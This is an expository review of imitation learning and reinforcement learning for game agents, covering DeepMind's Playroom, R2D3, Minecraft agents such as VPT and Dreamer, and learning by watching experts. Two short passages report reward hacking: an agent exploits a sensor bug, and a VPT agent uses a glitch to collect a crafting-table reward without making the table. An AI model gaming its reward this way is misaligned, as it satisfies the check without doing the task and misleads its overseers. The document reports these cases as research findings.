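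The Playroom is an L-shaped room with furniture, shelves and toys, which a video-game engine rearranges at random for every episode. Two players share it, a setter and a solver. The setter sees a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around, and types a request or question in their own words. The solver then tries to carry out the request or answer the question. An episode lasts at most two minutes.

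Paid participants recorded 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds each, a little over a year of play in total. The episodes contained 320,144 different setter messages. The agents used much the same controls as the people. An agent received a small colour image and the text of the conversation. Fifteen times a second, it could turn its view as if with a mouse, press movement keys, grab or release an object, or say a word from a list of about 550. People took an average of 28 seconds to complete a task, or about 420 decisions at the agent's pace.

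### The case against starting from reward

Nobody could write a program that recognises success at 320,144 different tasks, so people would have to watch the agent and supply the reward. Abramson and colleagues report that untrained agents succeeded about 0% of the time. Even if an agent succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a judge would have to watch for about 33 hours, at two minutes per attempt, before seeing the first success. Until then the judge would mark every attempt "failed", and the agent couldn't learn from identical verdicts which of its actions were better.

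A yes-or-no verdict on an attempt can carry at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a verdict carries no more than about 0.011 bits, so it would take nearly 90 of them to give as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time. Judges could also say which of two failed attempts was better. Abramson and colleagues thought this could help, but expected that people would still have to watch a great many attempts before the agent became tolerable.

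They also appealed to the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for how much more reward an expert earns than an agent:

V* − V = Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ [π*(a | s) − π(a | s)] · Q(s, a)

V* and V are the average total rewards of the expert and the agent, and π* and π are their policies. d*(s) is how often the expert meets situation s in an attempt. Q(s, a) is the reward the agent would collect if it took action a in situation s and then followed its own policy.

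Suppose a task takes two choices, the right toy and then the right piece of furniture to put it on. The expert always chooses correctly, while the agent is right half the time at each choice and so succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. The gap between their success rates is 3/4. Picking the right toy gives the agent only a 1/2 chance of success, because it will still choose the wrong furniture half the time. The expert's probability of picking the right toy is 1/2 higher than the agent's, so this choice contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the gap. Choosing the right furniture after the right toy guarantees success, so that choice contributes 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

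The sum covers the situations the expert visits, such as standing at the bed with the right toy in hand. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches them, so it can't learn what to do there, and without that practice it doesn't perform well enough to reach them more often. Recordings of experts could help because they show exactly these situations, and if the agent chose the same actions as the expert in them, every term in the sum would be zero.

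However, the lemma is true of any two policies, so it doesn't prove that learning from reward must be slow. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, far from the positions that professionals reach. But its opponent was equally weak, so it won half its games from the start and every result was informative. An agent can also close the gap without copying, by taking different actions that work just as well. The point about uninformative verdicts is the stronger argument, and it is mainly about how much human attention training requires.

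### Cloning and auxiliary losses

The basic training method was behavioural cloning, with the loss summed over movements and words. But people do nothing at most moments and speak especially rarely. A typical recording of a setter had one message in about 2,000 time steps. Networks trained only to predict these actions learned to use language very poorly.

Abramson and colleagues therefore added auxiliary losses, which are extra training tasks that affect what the network learns to detect. In one task, the network had to predict whether an image and a setter's message came from the same episode. A request to lift a red robot often occurs with images of a red robot in the middle of the view, so the network learns what the words refer to. The task also provides a training signal at every time step, even when the player does nothing.

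In the other exercise, the network had to tell whether a named object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The simulator supplied the correct answers, which the finished agent would not receive. These answers would be harder to get in a real room, where people would have to label the images.

### A reward for resembling people

Cloning gives the agent no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so they can compound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method, GAIL, that provides this practice. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations what reward the teacher seems to be pursuing and then trains an agent on that reward. Many such methods are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning for each new guess at the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that, if nothing restricts the guesses, the final agent meets the same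 situations and takes the same actions as often as the teacher. They then designed GAIL to aim for this match directly.

GAIL trains two networks against each other. The discriminator receives samples of behaviour from the teacher and the agent, and estimates the probability D that a sample came from the teacher. The agent learns by reinforcement, and in the Playroom its reward at each step was

r = −log(1 − D)

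This reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5, and 2.30 when D is 0.9. If people are in some situation nine times as often as the agent, the best possible estimate there is 0.9, and the high reward encourages the agent to enter that situation more often. An agent that has strayed can learn in this way to return to situations that people get into. As the agent learns this, its samples become harder to tell apart from people's, and the reward changes. In the ideal case, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess.

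So GAIL uses reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from demonstrations and measures how closely the agent resembles people instead of whether it succeeds. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) rates GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, as more sample-efficient than cloning. It needs fewer demonstrations, but it requires practice that cloning does not.

The Playroom discriminator received about one second of images and text at a time, but not the agent's actions. It could have learned to recognise human recordings by accidental details, such as the exact colour of a few pixels. To prevent this, Abramson and colleagues randomly cropped and distorted the images and also trained the discriminator to match images to messages. In one episode, the agent had to put a white robot on the bed, and it received reward around when it found the robot and when it put it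 down. When the researchers kept the images but changed the request to a robot of a colour not in the room, the reward mostly disappeared.

The same network learned both roles, so a copy of it could act as the setter and give the solver tasks to practise on, but early in training its requests were often impossible. Half of the best agent's practice episodes therefore replayed a human setter's actions in the original room.

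### What each part of the training added

Abramson and colleagues first compared the parts of their training method on a single task, putting a named object on the bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. An agent trained with GAIL and auxiliary losses but without cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour. An agent trained with cloning alone put objects on the bed but seemed to pick them at random. Adding either GAIL or the auxiliary losses to cloning helped, the auxiliary losses at least as much as GAIL, and combining all three worked best.

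The researchers concluded that GAIL is better at improving existing behaviour than at creating it. This is probably because a randomly moving agent is so easy to tell from a person that almost everything it does earns a reward close to zero. It would then lack useful feedback, as an agent judged by a human would.

For the full range of tasks, people watched recordings and judged whether the agents had succeeded. Abramson and colleagues also wrote six tests with standard wording that a program could score. Agents had to lift an object, go somewhere, put one object near another, name a colour, say whether something was in the room, or count objects. The researchers never used the scores as rewards.

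| Solver | Success as judged by people | Lift | Go | Position | Colour | Existence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 90% | 93% | 84% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| Cloning, auxiliary losses, GAIL and replay | 57% | 79% | 69% | 37% | 57% | 72% | 28% |
| Cloning, auxiliary losses and GAIL | 47% | 76% | 64% | 32% | 47% | 61% | 32% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% | 55% | 47% | 19% | 43% | 69% | 34% |
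| Cloning alone | 20% | 13% | 35% | 14% | 18% | 59% | 27% |
| Cloning alone, without images | 2% | 0% | 17% | 2% | 14% | 56% | 28% |

The best agent did about equally well with live human setters, succeeding 59% of the time. The auxiliary losses, which involve no reward, accounted for 17 points of its 37-point lead over cloning alone in the judges' ratings. All the agents learned from the same human recordings, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, although those trained with GAIL also practiced in the room. Abramson and colleagues ran each kind of training only twice and used scores on the six tests to choose which trained network to evaluate.

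The agents trained with GAIL completed more tasks than the clones but were worse at predicting what people did in recordings held back from training. AlphaGo Zero showed the same pattern with professional Go moves. The Playroom agents did not necessarily find different ways of doing the tasks, because much of what a clone learns to predict is the exact timing of small movements, which matters little for whether the right toy ends up on the bed.

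### Why counting failed

On counting questions, the best agent overall scored 28%, the same as an agent that could not see the room. The correct answers ranged from zero to five but were usually zero, one or two, so an agent could get this score by giving common answers. Cloning with auxiliary losses scored highest on counting, at 34%, but with standard errors of up to three points, even that score is weak evidence that the agent was counting.

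A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because about 60,000 of the recorded episodes, a tenth of the total, used the counting prompt. The form of the examples may matter more. In the small counting tasks, the teacher pointed at or touched each object, so the demonstrations showed the count as it progressed. A person in the Playroom could look around, count silently and type "three". The recording would contain the camera movements and the answer, but not the counting itself. GAIL could hardly correct this, since a discriminator given one second of play can't check a number against objects spread around an L-shaped room. Nobody tested these explanations. One test would be to have the human solvers count aloud or touch each object as they count.

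### New combinations of familiar things

To test generalisation, Abramson and colleagues removed the roughly 23,000 training episodes that contained an orange duck. They kept episodes with other orange objects and with ducks of other colours. The trained agent then had to lift an orange duck in a room that also held ducks of other colours, and to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on episodes with orange ducks.

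They also tested how much the agent could transfer from other tasks to positioning objects. They removed the roughly 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place" from the training data, then put back only some of them. With an eighth of these episodes (about 9,000) and all the episodes of other tasks, the agent reached 60% of its score with the complete data. With the same eighth alone, it reached 7%. It also scored higher with the eighth and the other tasks than with all the positioning episodes alone. Positioning an object involves finding and lifting it, so the agent could learn much of the task from episodes with other instructions.

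Agents can also learn such combinations from reward, without demonstrations. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, had already trained an agent this way in a simpler 3D room. It learned to lift every object in a set but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When it then had to put the remaining objects there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

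The variety of the practice mattered greatly. In a smaller experiment with ten objects, the agent practised putting only three of them on the bed. It succeeded 99% of the time with those three, but only 63% of the time with the other seven. In a flat grid world with the same kind of task, the success rate with unpractised objects was 40%. The grid-world agent saw the whole world from above, and when the researchers instead gave it a limited view centred on itself, its success rate rose to 60%.

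### The comparison that is missing

Hill and colleagues' result also limits the argument for starting with imitation, because their agent learned to put a named object on a bed from reward alone. Their task was easier than those in the Playroom. The room was small and held few objects, the instructions had a fixed form, and the agent could practise lifting as well as putting. Above all, a program judged each attempt, so thousands of failures took computing time but no human attention.

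In the Playroom study, no agent trained from scratch on the true reward for a task. The researchers could have tried this with the bed task, because they had a program that detected which object was on the bed, but they used the program only to score agents trained in other ways. GAIL without cloning failed, but that result can't replace the missing experiment, because GAIL rewarded agents for resembling people and its reward kept changing. Abramson and colleagues therefore argued that imitation was the better way to start, but did not measure whether it was. Their argument is convincing for open-ended requests that only people can judge, but it doesn't settle whether imitation is the better start for tasks that a program can score.

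### Better clones, then human feedback

The same team's next agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), did not use GAIL. It combined cloning with the task of matching images to messages, and dropped the task that needed the simulator's answers. The new agent also chose eight movements in a row before looking again. The researchers suggested reasons why this might help but said the cause was unclear. Theorists have since given different reasons why such bursts can make cloning more stable. When trained on the old Playroom recordings, the new agent did 20% better on average in the scripted tests than the earlier clone with auxiliary losses, so that clone could evidently be improved on without reward.

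They then trained it on almost three years of recordings from the Playhouse, a larger environment with several rooms. It succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, 75% of the human rate. Counting was still among its weaker skills, though the test was unreliable, and correcting the program's scoring could change the result by up to 30%.

At first, the agent could not follow an instruction to clear a table because the recordings it was trained on contained no such request. About an hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best performance. It needed less than 12 hours of demonstrations for an unfamiliar object, a drum. The agent needed so few new examples because it had already learned from years of other recordings how to move around, recognise furniture and pick things up.

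In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues added the human judgements they had thought useless for an untrained agent. People watched recorded episodes and marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. They made about 5.1 million marks, which the researchers used to train a network that gives every moment of an episode a score U. For two moments with scores U₁ and U₂, the estimated probability that a mark between them is positive is

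1 / (1 + e^(−(U₂ − U₁)))

A rise of 1 in the score U corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a rise of 2 corresponds to 88%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so it gains reward for picking up the right object and loses reward for dropping it in the wrong place. Like reward shaping, this gives feedback during the task, but people decide what counts as progress.

The reinforcement learning started from a clone and continued alongside cloning. The clone's score for placing one object next to another had stopped improving, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled it. In live interactions, the new agent succeeded 89% of the time, or 93% of the human rate. It finished tasks sooner than the clone and did better than a clone with more than twice as many parameters. It improved more at moving and handling objects than at answering questions.

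For building towers, the researchers collected judgements of the improved agent and trained it again. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for the clone, 57% after one round, and 72% after two, compared with 61% for people. Such an agent can outperform its teachers because the reward favours attempts that make progress over typical ones. But the two rounds also used about 121,000 extra episodes of people asking agents to build towers, so the agent had more information than the clone as well as a different kind of training.

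The 2022 study included agents trained on the true rewards for the six scripted tests. They did well on those tests but poorly on 162 more varied scenarios in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The researchers label these agents as combining cloning and reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what agents learn from reward alone. These agents had also practised on six kinds of standard instruction, while the agent trained on human judgements had practised on thousands of different requests. The narrow practice may therefore have done as much harm as the scripted rewards.

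Once the network that scores behaviour exists, nobody has to watch each attempt, so 1,000 failures no longer take up 33 hours of a judge's time. An agent could then train from scratch on the network's scores, which would test more directly whether imitation has to come first. The researchers do not report such an experiment, and they warn that a learned reward is useful only for behaviour close to what raters have judged. Their raters had watched people and agents that had already learned from people, but never an agent that moved at random.

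## Finding diamonds in Minecraft with and without human play

None of the Playroom studies trained an agent from scratch on a task's true reward. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, the source of the simulated baseball task, reports such an experiment on eight tasks in another of DeepMind's 3D worlds. In each task, the agent must complete several steps to reach a large apple, usually the only reward. In one task, it must push a block onto a sensor of the same colour to open a door. The positions, colours and shapes of objects change between episodes, so replaying a teacher's key presses would not work.

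### Mixing demonstrations with the agent's own experience

The agent in that study, R2D3, learns by Q-learning, using a recurrent network that estimates the value of each action. It trains on the experience of 256 copies of the agent playing at once and on 100 demonstrations of the task, recorded by three people. Each update uses 32 short sequences, each drawn from the demonstrations with a fixed probability, the demo ratio, and otherwise from the agent's own play. At a demo ratio of 1/256, the agent trains on one demonstrated sequence every eight updates on average.

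As in Lu and McClelland's counting experiment, the agent learns from demonstrations using the same Q-learning update it applies to its own play, and the loss has no term that encourages copying. From the recorded successes, the agent can learn that standing near the right block is likely to lead to reward long before it has earned an apple itself.

The agents' early behaviour fits this account. After 5 billion steps of the block-pushing task, an agent without demonstrations was still wandering at random, while R2D3 spent more time near the blocks and pushed them more often. At 12 billion steps, R2D3 could push blocks onto the sensor but had not learned that the colours must match. It didn't begin to improve through its own rewards until about 20 billion steps.

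The agent without demonstrations was R2D3 with the demo ratio set to zero. It earned no reward on any of the eight tasks, even after at least 10 billion steps of training. Agents with the same network design that only imitated the same 100 demonstrations also failed to learn any of the tasks, as did an agent that used demonstrations and reward but had no memory. R2D3 learned six tasks and did at least as well as the average demonstrator on four of them. The comparison between R2D3 and the agent without demonstrations is one of the fairest of its kind, because both had the same network, controls, reward and opportunity to practise.

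The researchers varied the demo ratio, the share of training data taken from demonstrations, across 120 training runs. The smallest ratio, 1/256, was best on four of the six tasks, and the ratio made little difference on the other two. In the survival game, agents did best when a quarter of the data came from expert games, but the expert there was a program that could supply many games. A hundred baseball demonstrations contain only about 1,200 overlapping sequences. If these were sampled evenly, each would come up about once every 150 updates at a ratio of one quarter, and once every 10,000 updates at 1/256. The researchers suspect that larger ratios make the agent fit these few recordings too closely.

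In one task, R2D3 learned a method that none of the demonstrations showed. A door stayed open only while an object touched a sensor on the wall. The demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one rested against the sensor, which left them free to walk through. R2D3 instead exploited a bug in the program. Pressing a block against the sensor in a particular way kept the sensor on after the block was gone. After the researchers fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks.

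With better demonstrations, R2D3 learned one of the two tasks it had previously failed to learn. The agent had to throw one object across a gap and carry another around it, and only 54% of the original demonstrations succeeded. With 30 more demonstrations, the agent solved the task in every training run.

### Why a diamond is hard to reach by chance

Minecraft generates a new landscape of blocks for each game, and the player starts with nothing. To get a diamond, the player first collects logs and turns them into planks, sticks and a crafting table. The player uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. From cobblestone, the player makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore and a furnace to smelt it. The player then uses the iron to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

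Small chances of failure compound over such a chain. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of 12 items once it has the previous one, it gets the last item in 28% of games. With a 50% chance per item, it gets the last one in only one game out of 4,096.

An agent that plays at random with an ordinary mouse and keyboard hardly ever gets even the first log, because it must face a tree and hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. If it presses the button at random half the time, its chance of holding it that long is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. This is a longer version of the corridor with one right path.

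The last step is to search for diamonds, which lie deep underground and mostly out of sight. *EviCraft* (2026) measured the difficulty of this search with agents built on several lighter "Flash" AI models. When the agents knew only what they had perceived, 82–92% of runs reached the iron pickaxe but only 32–40% reached a diamond. When they could also look up what was hidden in the part of the world the game had loaded, 76–94% reached a diamond.

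### Cloning internet videos, then adding reward

People have posted huge amounts of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) filled in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. If the view swings left, the player has probably moved the mouse left. Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one, which depends on what the player intends to do.

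The network learned from 1,962 hours of paid play with recorded actions, and it correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not trained on. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of video and kept the roughly 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without logos or other overlays. They labelled these videos with the network's guesses about the players' actions and trained a clone on them. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of paid play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the network to label the videos.

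The clone could chop trees and sometimes make a crafting table, but it averaged 0.19 tables per hour against the paid players' 5.44. After further cloning on videos of the first minutes of a game, it made 2.5 times as many tables but learned no new skills. When the researchers instead used recordings of paid players building houses, it also learned to make wooden and stone tools.

They then trained agents by reward to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Agents earned points for every item on the way, with more for later ones: 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe, 8/3 for each diamond and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Training took about 1.4 million episodes, or 233,000 hours of game time.

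An agent that started from random weights, with the same controls and rewards, earned almost no reward. It occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the general clone learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore. The agent that started from the early-game clone made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Paid players who were given the same goal and ten minutes made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

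This shows that human play can enable an agent to find diamonds when it would otherwise learn almost nothing. Each kind of training was run only once because more runs would have been too expensive, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The successful agent also needed a penalty for straying from the clone, similar to the one that kept Diplomacy agents close to human habits. Without it, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and made only the four items that the early-game clone could already make. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot skills before it could use them. For example, the clone had trained on videos of people smelting iron, but an agent that is still learning to chop wood gets no reward for remembering how to smelt. The penalty preserved such skills, then fell to about 14% of its starting strength after 4,000 updates, which let the agent depart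 further from human habits.

As in the stacking task, reward led an agent to exploit a fault in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a VPT agent used a glitch to collect the reward for making a crafting table without getting a usable table. The researchers suggested that the early-game clone was a better starting point because it was already more inclined to gather resources and make tools. An agent that goes on to make better tools loses more reward by using the glitch than it gains.

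### Practising inside a learned model of the game

DreamerV3 reached diamonds without any human play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, a study that *Nature* published in 2025, trained it from scratch with reinforcement learning. The program learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, including any reward. It then practises in sequences that the model imagines and learns from the results:

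1. The agent plays and stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to predict the next situation and reward from these records.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the model imagines what would happen over the next 16 steps if the agent followed its current policy.
4. A second network estimates the reward still to come after those steps, and the policy shifts towards actions that lead to more reward than expected.

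If the agent finds iron once, the world model can learn from that experience and let the agent practise similar situations many times. A method like REINFORCE would normally use the attempt for one update and then discard it. The world model can also learn from unrewarded play, because every step shows what an action does. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the training signal in 14 other tasks, performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the agent's observations, and less on predicting rewards.

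Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of game time. Each agent trained for nine days on a single graphics processor. The researchers used the same settings as in over 150 other tasks, without tuning them for Minecraft. Several other strong reinforcement learners made an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

These agents explored under easier conditions than VPT, however. They crafted items with single commands, whereas VPT had to drag them around a menu with the mouse. They received a list of what they were carrying as well as a small image. They could also break a block without holding down a key for long, the requirement that makes a log so hard to get by chance. Even the weaker learners reached the iron pickaxe under these conditions, so the easier controls probably explain much of the difference between DreamerV3 and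 VPT's agent with random weights.

### Learning from recordings without playing

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) again used human play but didn't let the agent practise in the game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings that Baker and colleagues had released. It first learned a world model from the videos and actions, then learned to copy the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for departing from the policy it had learned by copying the players.

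Unlike the survival-game agents that trained only on expert play, Dreamer 4 can try actions that the recordings don't show, though this helps only if its model predicts the results correctly. To test the model, a person played inside it and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. But the model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

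Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. The agents in the table used mouse and keyboard controls and trained on the same recordings. All but one of the agents received a sequence of subtasks during the test, such as "mine logs" and then "craft planks". Gemma 3 is Google's model for images and text.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
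| Clone trained from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Clone built on Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Clone built on the world model, without subtasks | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Clone built on the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning in the model raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and reduced the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The difference for diamonds is less certain, since 0.7% represents seven games with diamonds, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%.

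The subtasks mattered more than the reinforcement learning for making an iron pickaxe. Without them, the clone built on the world model made the pickaxe in 0.1% of games. Dreamer 4 therefore relied on people for the order of the steps as well as for examples of how to carry them out.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's clone with 100 times less data. That ratio is based on the 270,000 hours of video before filtering, but VPT trained on only about 70,000 of them, which makes the factor closer to 28. Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with the early-game clone, which made no pickaxes in their test, rather than with the house-building clone, which had learned to make stone tools. Their own clone, trained from random weights on part of the 2,541 hours, made stone pickaxes, so the number of hours does not reliably predict what a clone will learn.

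Like VPT, Dreamer 4's world model could learn well from videos with few recorded actions. Training with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video improved its predictions of an action's effects by 85% or 100% as much as training with all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. When the model received actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes, it still predicted the effects of actions quite well in two strange-looking regions for which it had only video without actions.

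### Why the diamond results cannot be ranked

| Agent | Human play | Own play | Controls | Game length | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, early-game clone then reward | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours to label it | About 233,000 hours | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | In almost 20% of games |
| VPT network, reward from random weights | None | About 233,000 hours | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | None |
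| DreamerV3 | None | About 1,400 hours | Simplified | Up to 30 minutes | Every agent found one during training |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | In 0.7% of games |

DreamerV3's result counts agents that found a diamond at any point in training, so it can't be compared with a success rate per game. VPT's advantage over Dreamer 4 is also larger than their success rates show, because VPT's agent had only ten minutes per game, while Dreamer 4 took 20.7 minutes on average when it succeeded. However, VPT's agent had practised in the game for more than 26 years.

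All of the agents had rewards for intermediate steps towards a diamond. VPT's reward covered each item in the chain, DreamerV3's followed a sequence of 12 items, and Dreamer 4 learned separate rewards for 20 tasks. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested how much such rewards matter in Craftium, a similar 3D world. A standard reinforcement learner with a reward only for the diamond made negligible progress. With intermediate rewards generated by an AI model, it consistently learned to gather wood, stone, iron and diamond in order. It had no demonstrations, but creating the rewards required knowledge of that order. DreamerV3 likewise succeeded without human examples, but this doesn't show that an agent can succeed without human knowledge of the task.

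The time limit varies in other work too. The competition rules in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) allow 15 minutes per game and require agents to train from scratch. Controls vary even more. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), the agents ran on a general-purpose Google model and wrote programs to control their characters, so they didn't have to learn mouse movements from pixels. Beating the game goes far beyond finding diamonds, but these agents had learned from human text, so their success doesn't show what reward alone can achieve.

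A better way to test the value of human play would be to train DreamerV3 with VPT's controls, rewards and time limit, once from scratch and once with human demonstrations in its replay buffer. If the agent trained from scratch still learned to find diamonds, the world model would be the likely reason. If it never collected a log, the simplified controls would have been essential to DreamerV3's earlier success.

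### A check in a simpler world

*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) compared cloning, reward and a combination of the two with the same controls. People had eight minutes to collect as many of 325 coins as they could in a virtual field 160 metres on each side. Most of the coins lay in four clusters. The study used 50 runs by five people, who had practised the day before and collected 244 coins on average.

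The researchers trained a separate clone on each human run, and none matched the people. They then trained the clones by reward for 10 million steps, with one point per coin. Of the 50 agents, 39 beat the human average and 31 beat the run they had copied. But none collected more than 85% of the coins, which people did in 10% of their runs. Agents trained by reward alone fell far short after the same number of steps. Giammarino and colleagues say that such agents might reach human level with much more practice. Ten million steps is about 2,900 runs, so human examples saved a lot of practice even in a task that doesn't require a long chain of tools.

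The researchers also moved the coins and trained the agents for another 2 million steps. Afterwards, 92% of the agents that had learned by cloning and then from reward collected more than 80% of the coins, compared with 18% of those that started this training as clones. However, the first group had practised for 10 million more steps before the change, and the test included no agents that had previously learned from reward alone. The test shows that practice helped the agents adapt, but not whether starting with human examples made them better or worse at adapting.

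## Watching an expert while acting

In the Minecraft studies, the agents received human play as recordings, and the researchers decided how training would use them. An agent can also share its world with an expert that is doing the same task, like the learner in Price and Boutilier's work. It then sees the expert as another moving object and gets no record of the expert's actions. If the agent trains only on its own reward, it has no explicit training signal to copy the expert or even look at it, so it has to discover whether watching helps.

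### Following a teacher who knows where the goal is

Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, put a learner and a teacher in a small grid world with two rooms. In every episode, the goal was in one of eight corners, picked at random. The teacher knew where the goal was and went straight to it, then reappeared somewhere else and went to the goal again. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal. It saw the rooms from above, and the researchers varied whether it could also see the goal, the teacher or both.

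When the learner could see the goal, the teacher made no difference to how fast it learned or how well it did in the end. When the goal was hidden, a learner on its own had to search the corners, visiting 4.5 of them on average. A learner that could see the teacher did no better at first, but then it began to use the teacher's movements and reached the goal in far fewer steps.

The pattern was similar for a learner that saw only its immediate surroundings. In a single room, where it could see most of the floor, the teacher did not help. With more rooms, the learner sought out the teacher and stayed close to it. Without further training, an agent trained in up to four rooms could follow a teacher through nine rooms to goals in places it had never seen.

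When the teacher was absent, the same agent waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear, unless a goal was in view. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 25% to 100%. The agent could then find goals by itself.

The learner could benefit from the teacher without copying it. In one test, two fruits looked the same to the learner, and the fruit that rewarded the teacher penalised the learner. A learner with a memory worked out which fruit the teacher was heading for and took the other one, whereas a clone of the teacher would have gone to the wrong fruit.

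### Why plain reinforcement learners ignored the experts

Borsa's teacher knew something that the learner could not see, but many experts are only more skilled. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents learn from such experts. In their game, Goal Cycle, three identical tiles are placed randomly on a grid, and an agent has to cycle through them repeatedly in an order that it does not know. It earns 1 point for the first tile and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The experts also had to find the order by trial and error. Every agent's colour shifted from red towards blue as it earned reward and went back to red after a mistake, so a learner could see who was doing well.

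Three tiles allow only two orders, so a single guess reveals the right one. An agent that remembers the result incurs at most one penalty and then scores a point at every tile. But an agent that has not yet learned to do this, and picks one of the other two tiles at random, loses an average of (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25 points per visit, so reward pushes it towards stopping after the first tile. Every agent that trained alone ended up doing that, as did every plain reinforcement learner that trained next to experts.

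Ndousse and colleagues explain the second failure with the example of an agent that sees an expert unlock a door for the first time. A policy-gradient learner learns nothing from this unless it also earns reward in that episode. Q-learning hardly helps, because an agent that has learned to expect no reward anywhere also expects none at the open door and receives none. An agent that always stops after one tile is in much the same position, since it earns one point whatever the experts do.

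The remedy was an auxiliary loss, like those in the Playroom, that trained the network to predict its next view from its current view and its own action. Experts move around in these views, so the network predicts badly until it can anticipate where they will go. The loss gives the network something to learn from at every step, with or without reward, but does not reward it for copying.

With the prediction loss, most agents that trained next to experts outscored them, while the others failed to learn the task. The successful ones waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties, then followed it. Agents with the same loss but no experts still stopped after one tile. Training agents to reproduce the current view instead of predicting the next one also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from having something to learn before any reward arrived.

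When wrong tiles carried no penalty, agents explored for themselves and did not come to rely on the experts. When the experts were less skilled, learners still did better than agents trained alone, but only one in five outperformed the experts.

### New worlds, and no experts

Ndousse and colleagues then tested the agents in three new settings: Goal Cycle with four tiles, a set of four rooms and a maze. Each setting included experts familiar with it. The agents that had learned to follow experts did well in all three. Behavioural clones of the three-tile experts did worse than the experts they copied in every setting. Even the three-tile experts themselves did badly with four tiles, which allow six orders instead of two, and repeatedly incurred penalties.

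This is good evidence that the skill of following an expert transfers, but it is a weak test of cloning. The clones had copied experts that worked out the order for themselves, so they had probably seen few examples of one agent following another. A clone of an agent that follows experts might have transferred just as well.

In one training run, the researchers also tracked how well the agent did alone. It first learned to find the order by itself, but after about 500,000 episodes it began to depend on the experts, and its solo score fell. The researchers then restarted training from that point with experts in only a quarter of the episodes. The agent kept both skills, and by itself it did better than agents that had always trained alone. This shows that an agent can keep a skill learned from experts after they are gone, although a single run can't show how reliably this happens.

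### GoalCycle3D and remembering what the expert did

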